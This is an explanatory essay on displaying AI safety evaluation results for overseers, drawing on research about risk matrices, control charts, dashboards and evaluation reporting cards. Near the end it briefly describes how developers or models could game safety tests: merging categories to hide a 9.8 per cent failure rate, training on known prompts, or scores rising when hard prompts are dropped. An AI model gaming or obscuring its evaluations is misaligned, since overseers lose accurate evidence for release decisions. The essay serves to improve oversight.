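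*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested such designs in two online experiments with 2,699 people in the UK. Participants saw one or two invented flood risks and answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two measures had reduced a likelihood more. The first experiment compared three shapes of matrix with a paragraph of text. Participants scored significantly better than with text only when the matrix's cells grew larger with the risk, and the advantage was small (7.75 correct answers against 7.21).

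The second experiment also varied the labels. The researchers told everyone that each level was five times the previous one, so the groups differed only in whether the labels reminded them of it.

| Average correct answers out of 18 | Labels 1–5 | Labels 1–625 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix, separate key | 7.60 | 10.32 |
| Standard matrix, key on the axes | 7.84 | 10.86 |
| Text, separate key | 7.23 | 10.91 |
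| Text, key worked into the sentences | 7.09 | 9.19 |

Across all designs, geometric labels raised the average from 7.61 to 10.39, by far the largest effect in either experiment. Most of the improvement remained when the researchers left out questions that participants could answer by reading the new labels. Text with geometric labels did better than a matrix with ordinary ones, so the choice of scale seems to matter more than the choice between text and a matrix. A matrix might help more if readers had twenty risks to compare instead of two.

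Geometric labels have small drawbacks. They made people very slightly worse at reading a single value, and more participants preferred the familiar labels (42 per cent against 35). A label such as 625 can also make a rough estimate look exact. Sutherland and colleagues did not test colours or ways of showing uncertainty.

AILuminate's grades also hide an uneven scale. "Very Good", "Good" and "Fair" sound like equal steps, but the upper limit of "Good" is three times that of "Very Good", and the upper limit of "Fair" is twice that of "Good". MLCommons could print the multiple beside the grade, as in "Fair, 1.6 times the reference rate". We can infer fairly safely that this would help overseers, because they too would be comparing sizes on an uneven scale.

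Control charts show the limits of ordinary variation, which helps readers decide whether a change needs an explanation. *The use of control charts by laypeople and hospital decision-makers* (Schmidtke, Watson and Vlaev, 2017) reports experiments in which participants identified unusual results more accurately with control charts than without them. Participants had only limited success in applying this to harder questions, such as whether to investigate.

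Hospitals can learn to use control charts with fairly little training. Kudrna, Bird and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions*, studied English hospitals where board members had about 90 minutes of training and analysts and other staff had a day. In ten trained hospitals, control charts rose from 7 to 21 per cent of all charts in the board papers. In ten similar hospitals without training, they rose from 0.6 to 1.2 per cent.

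The results varied widely. One trained hospital went from no control charts to 72 per cent, while two had none before or after. Many of the charts were also hard to interpret. Of the 449 control charts in the whole sample, 107 had no labels on their limits, and another 191 had limits labelled only as upper and lower, with no indication of how wide a range they marked.

Hospitals were not randomly assigned to the training, so those that took it may have been keener to change. Schmidtke, Kudrna and colleagues (2024) later ran a randomised trial, *Cluster randomised evaluation of a training intervention*, and found that the use of control charts rose in both groups. They suggest that the practice was spreading across English hospitals anyway, or from trained hospitals to the others. The earlier comparison may therefore overstate the effect of training.

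Neither evaluation shows that boards made better decisions. The best evidence of a practical benefit comes from a French trial in surgical departments, which the review *Training and education provided to local change champions within implementation trials* summarises. Over two years, major adverse events after surgery fell by 0.9 percentage points more in departments with control charts than in those without, or about one fewer in every 110 operations. But the departments with charts also had structured meetings, logbooks and three days of training, so the difference can't be attributed to the charts alone.

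For an AI test with n prompts, where earlier versions of a model had an average violation rate of p, the limits would be:

p ± 3 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

If the average failure rate is 1 per cent and each version is tested on 1,000 prompts, the control limits run from about 0.1 to 1.9 per cent, so a new version at 1.8 per cent would be within the ordinary range. But control charts assume that results vary around a steady average, and developers keep changing their models. A hospital gets a new figure every month from much the same wards, while an AI company may have only a handful of earlier versions scored on the same test. If those versions were improving quickly, their average would be too lenient a standard for the next one. Until there is a longer series, showing an interval around each result is safer.

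The third tested design starts with an overview and puts the details on separate pages. In *Visualizing Self-Regulated Learner Profiles in Dashboards*, Mejia-Domenzain, Laini and colleagues (2023) built such a dashboard for university courses in which students study the material before class. Two overview pages summarised the students' habits and grouped the students into profiles, showing the typical grades for each profile. Five further pages covered particular habits, such as how regularly students worked and whether they kept up with the course.

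Ten university teachers explored the dashboard and then had to explain why some students in an imaginary course had done badly in an exam. Eight went straight to the profiles page, and the other two looked at the summary first. They had used the detailed pages earlier, mainly to learn what the habits meant. The teachers said the overview would be enough for planning help each week, although half had found the profiles confusing at first.

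The teachers liked this arrangement and thought of many ways to respond, but the researchers did not test whether the teachers' explanations were right. The profiles could also lead teachers to mistake a correlation for a cause. The best and worst profiles differed mainly in whether students kept up with the course, but students may fall behind because they find the material hard.

If overseers behave like these teachers, they will look for an explanation on the first page even when they can open the details, and they may not read something important that appears only in the details. The first page therefore has to show the worst results, not just link to them.

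### Designs not yet tested on overseers

Evaluation Cards, the reporting system that Reuel and colleagues built, lets a reader trace a score through five levels:

family → composite → benchmark → split → metric

A family is a group of related tests, a composite is a published index that combines several tests, a split is one part of a test, and a metric is the rule for scoring it. For example, "GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH" means that one organisation reported this accuracy for GPT-5 on the advanced questions in a 500-question version of the test. Ten of the twelve people the researchers interviewed had raised or discussed the loss of such detail.

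The system adds four signals to the scores:

| Signal | What the reader learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether basic settings needed to repeat the test are missing | Covers only a minimum of settings |
| Completeness | How much of a 28-item description of the benchmark exists | A full entry may still be poor |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and what risks the benchmark carries | Relies on reporters to describe their own relationship to the developer |
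| Comparability | Whether scores from different testers or set-ups differ by more than 5 per cent of the scale | Ignores chance |

The fixed five-point limit for comparability does not suit safety tests well. No warning appears if one tester finds a violation rate of 1 per cent and another finds 5 per cent, although the second rate is five times the first. But if two testers each give a model 100 questions and its true score is 50 per cent, their results will differ by more than five points nearly half the time by chance.

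Readers can choose between two modes that draw on the same records. Research mode lists the missing settings and the differences between set-ups. Summary mode, the default, is for policymakers and other non-specialists, and describes a missing setting in a plain sentence, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." This lets busy readers start with plain language while specialists can still get the details. However, a regulator and an engineer could come away with different impressions of the same result, and the researchers have not yet tested either mode systematically.

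EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, a guide to the system, tells readers that a blank means "not reported" and that the absence of a result is not evidence of safety. This addresses the tendency to read a blank as good news. But the guide goes too far when it treats an undisclosed detail as a claim that someone chose not to make, because the developer may have published the detail somewhere the system's software did not look. The guide also directs readers to a badge showing the percentage of a model's results that are fully documented, 36 per cent in its example. A hurried reader could easily mistake that figure for a safety score.

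*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that evaluators report who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They should also give their justifications, assumptions and limitations for each item. An overseer could then tell whether a clean result came from three months of testing with full access or a weekend of testing the finished product.

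The researchers scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators had tested, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for the integrity of the process. No report explained what would make its results out of date, such as further training of the model. This matters when a developer may replace a model within months. The main drawback of Audit Cards is that they take up evaluators' time, which is already short. Readers also can't easily verify what evaluators disclose about themselves.

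Another proposal is to show side by side a model's results before and after safeguards are added. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues illustrate this with four models from 2024 in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025). They measured each model's knowledge of potentially dangerous chemistry, then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests and counted how often the model complied.

| Model | Correct answers on chemistry | Complied with dangerous requests |
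|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

Overseers need both compliance rates and knowledge scores to tell these models apart. o1 had similar compliance rates to the two models below it, but it knew more, so an attacker who got past its safeguards would gain more. GPT-4o had similar knowledge scores to o1 but complied far more often. SecureBio's case shows why having both results is useful in practice, since GPT-6.2 Astra's weakness appeared only with some of its protections switched off.

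Bowen and colleagues call their risk thresholds arbitrary. They also had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used the knowledge test as a substitute. To make the real comparison, a developer has to test an unprotected version of the model and keep it secure. Outsiders can do this only if the developer gives them access.

Some designers want one critical failure to count regardless of the other results. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, September 2026) includes such rules. It rates an AI system from 0 ("Unacceptable") to 4 ("Excellent") on eight dimensions, including safety, fairness and human oversight. If at least 20 per cent of an agent's actions are unsafe, its safety rating is 0 and the framework flags it as unsuitable for deployment under the tested conditions. If the agent asks for confirmation before fewer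 than 80 per cent of high-impact or irreversible actions, its oversight rating cannot exceed 1.

These caps apply to single dimensions, and an average can still hide them. A system with a 0 for safety and a 4 for everything else would average:

(0 + 7 × 4) / 8 = 3.5

That score is halfway between "Good" and "Excellent". Raza and colleagues advise against a single total for this reason, but allow one if evaluators declare and justify the weights before scoring. Anyone who publishes a total should cap it too, or print the deployment warning beside it.

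A cap's usefulness also depends on its threshold. This one would not apply to an agent with 19 per cent unsafe actions. The framework's default scale for rates where lower is better is lenient too. It counts anything from 5 to just under 10 per cent as "Good", which would include Model A's violation rate of 9.8 per cent in its worst category. The researchers say they still need to calibrate the thresholds and validate the framework in real use.

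*From Source-Based Quizzes to Reteaching Decisions* (Sun, 2026) gives the most detailed advice on what to do with a display. It describes ClassQuest, a prototype that gives teachers a report on a class quiz, together with a protocol for deciding what to do next. Teachers first check who had the chance to answer a question, then whether someone has marked the answers, and then, if there was a second attempt, whether the same pupils took both. They choose an action only after these checks, and record the evidence, the remaining uncertainty, their decision and what they will check next.

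In one invented class of 30, 12 pupils answer correctly and three incorrectly, five answers await marking and ten pupils have not answered. The accuracy among marked answers is 80 per cent, which ClassQuest treats as a reason to move on. Sun adds the lowest and highest results that are still possible:

lowest = correct / pupils = 12 / 30 = 40%

highest = (correct + unmarked + missing) / pupils = 27 / 30 = 90%

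The software could recommend teaching the topic again, recapping it briefly or moving on, depending on the 15 unknown answers. The same calculation would suit AI tests in which some runs crash or the judge can't grade a response. If an agent fails 20 of 1,000 runs, passes 880 and the other 100 are ungraded, the usual violation rate, which excludes ungraded runs, is 2.2 per cent, but the true rate for all 1,000 could be from 2 to 12 per cent.

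A change in who takes part can look like progress. Suppose four of 20 pupils answer a question correctly, and only those four try again. If all four are right again, the class result rises from 20 to 100 per cent, although no pupil has improved. An AI model's score could rise in the same way if a new version ran out of time on the hardest prompts and the testers dropped those runs.

Sun checked the calculations in tens of thousands of constructed cases but has not tested whether the extra information changes teachers' decisions. Twenty pupils in Year 10 rated the usefulness of an earlier prototype at 8 out of 10 on average, but this is weak evidence of how teachers would read the report.

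### The two models redrawn

The table applies several of these ideas to models A and B, which both had an overall violation rate of 1.0 per cent. The ranges are 95 per cent intervals, and the testing gaps in the last two rows are invented.

| What the testers examined | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Category 12 | **9.8%** (8.1–11.8), [open 98 failed cases] | 1.0% (0.5–1.8), [open 10 failed cases] |
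| Each of categories 1–11 | 0.2% (0.1–0.7), [open 22 failed cases in total] | 1.0% (0.5–1.8), [open 110 failed cases in total] |
| All 12,000 prompts together | 1.0% (0.8–1.2) | 1.0% (0.8–1.2) |
| Category 12 with safeguards off | | |
| Long conversations | | |

*A blank means that nobody ran the test.*

Below the table, the reader finds a short form:

1. What do these results mean for the decision, and which of them matter most?
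2. What is still unknown, and what would change your mind?
3. The evaluator's verdict appears here after you save your answers.

The worst category comes first because the average hides it and readers may not read far past the first page. The average stays in the table for anyone who wants to estimate failures in ordinary use. The table has no colours or grades, so nobody can mistake a small score change that crosses a boundary for a large improvement.

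The intervals keep readers from looking for causes of differences that chance could produce, such as those that would appear between model B's categories in a real test. They account only for variation from the choice of prompts, not for mistakes by the judge.

Blank cells stop a reader from treating an untested area as a safe one. They work only if someone has listed the areas in advance, since a table built from the available results has no blanks. The display should also distinguish a test that nobody ran from one whose results are incomplete or confidential, just as ClassQuest's teachers need to know whether a pupil was absent or never got the question.

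Opening the links to failed cases is the closest an overseer can come to walking over to look at a student's work. The 98 responses might share one trick, which the developer could fix, or many might be harmless answers that the judge marked wrongly. The overseer doesn't have to read them all. If 20 chosen at random contain no marking errors, such errors probably account for fewer than 14 per cent of the 98. The failed cases don't include harmful answers that the judge passed, so the overseer should open a few passed cases too.

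The form asks for a reason before showing the verdict because a verdict can sway readers, as the AI's labels swayed the tutors. People can also bring their reasons to a meeting. At Greenbrook, a chair who had read the teachers' answers beforehand could have asked about their unspoken doubts. Readers should be free to change their minds after seeing the verdict, since it may be right, and the form should keep both answers. No study has tested this arrangement on overseers.

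### Objections to richer displays

Detail can overwhelm readers. In the second risk-matrix experiment, people who had the key worked into the text answered fewer questions correctly than people who had it separately, perhaps because the sentences became long and dense. The first group also saw less of the scale, which may explain part of the difference. Experts whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed said that policymakers often read evaluation reports only at a high level. This is a good reason to keep the first page short, as the redrawn table does, but not a reason to put an average on it, because "9.8 per cent in category 12" takes no longer to read than "1.0 per cent overall".

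Guidance may also distract, although the evidence from Pozdniakov and colleagues' dashboards is limited. Designers can reduce the risk by adding help only where it prevents a particular mistake. Mejia-Domenzain and colleagues also suggest leaving out dimensions that lead to no action. Leaving them out is sensible in a weekly class report but risky in AI safety, where an area may seem to need no action only because nobody has tested it properly.

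The objection to worst-case figures is more serious, because the worst of twelve results can look bad by chance. If model B's true failure rate is 1 per cent in every category and testers flag any category with 17 or more failures, they will flag at least one by mistake in about 27 per cent of tests. If they wait for 20 failures, this falls to about 4 per cent. With the stricter rule, testers would still easily catch model A's 98 failures, but they would miss many smaller problems.

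Developers can also improve a worst-case figure without improving the model. If model A's developer merged category 12 with two of the others, the combined category would have 102 failures in 3,000 prompts, or 3.4 per cent, and the display would no longer show the 9.8 per cent figure. To prevent this, someone other than the developer should set the categories before the test and keep them the same for every model. Fresh prompts would also help, because a developer who knows the old ones can train the model to pass them. Going back to averages would not solve the problem, because developers can manipulate an average by changing its weights.

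Finally, a richer form can become another checklist. Staufer and colleagues provide their Audit Card as a checklist, and their scoring system gives full marks on the review item to a report that admits it had no review and explains why. This was deliberate, because they were measuring disclosure and not quality, but a regulator who adopted the scores could end up rewarding well-documented bad tests. The reason field could fail in the same way if every reader wrote "Reviewed, no concerns".

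The form would be more useful if it asked fewer questions and if someone read and replied to the answers. A committee could also review a sample of old answers once it knows how the models behaved. This would give overseers some of the feedback teachers get during a lesson. A committee may not have time for this follow-up, but without it the form is probably not worth adding.

### When a simple alert is better

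A simple alert is better when people already agree what counts as a failure and what to do about it, especially if they have only seconds to act. This is largely why the advising dashboard suited teachers who had 50 seconds per classroom. Similarly, an engineer monitoring AI agents doesn't need intervals and a reason field when an agent is about to delete a shared file.

How certain an alert needs to be depends on the cost of each mistake. If p is the probability that the problem is real, L the loss from ignoring a real problem and C the cost of stopping needlessly, it makes sense to stop when:

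p > C / (C + L)

If a needless pause costs $10 and a lost file costs $10,000, pausing is worthwhile when the probability of losing the file exceeds 0.1 per cent. Almost all the alerts could be false and the system would still be useful, as long as people kept responding to them.

Release decisions rarely fit this pattern. Holding back a model can cost a company a great deal, the harm from releasing it may be hard to estimate, and a committee usually has time to look further. The committee can still use an alert to decide where to start, or to enforce a limit everyone accepted in advance, such as no release until a particular test is finished.

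Anyone who relies on an alert should check from time to time that it still works, for example by planting known failures among the test results and counting how many it flags.
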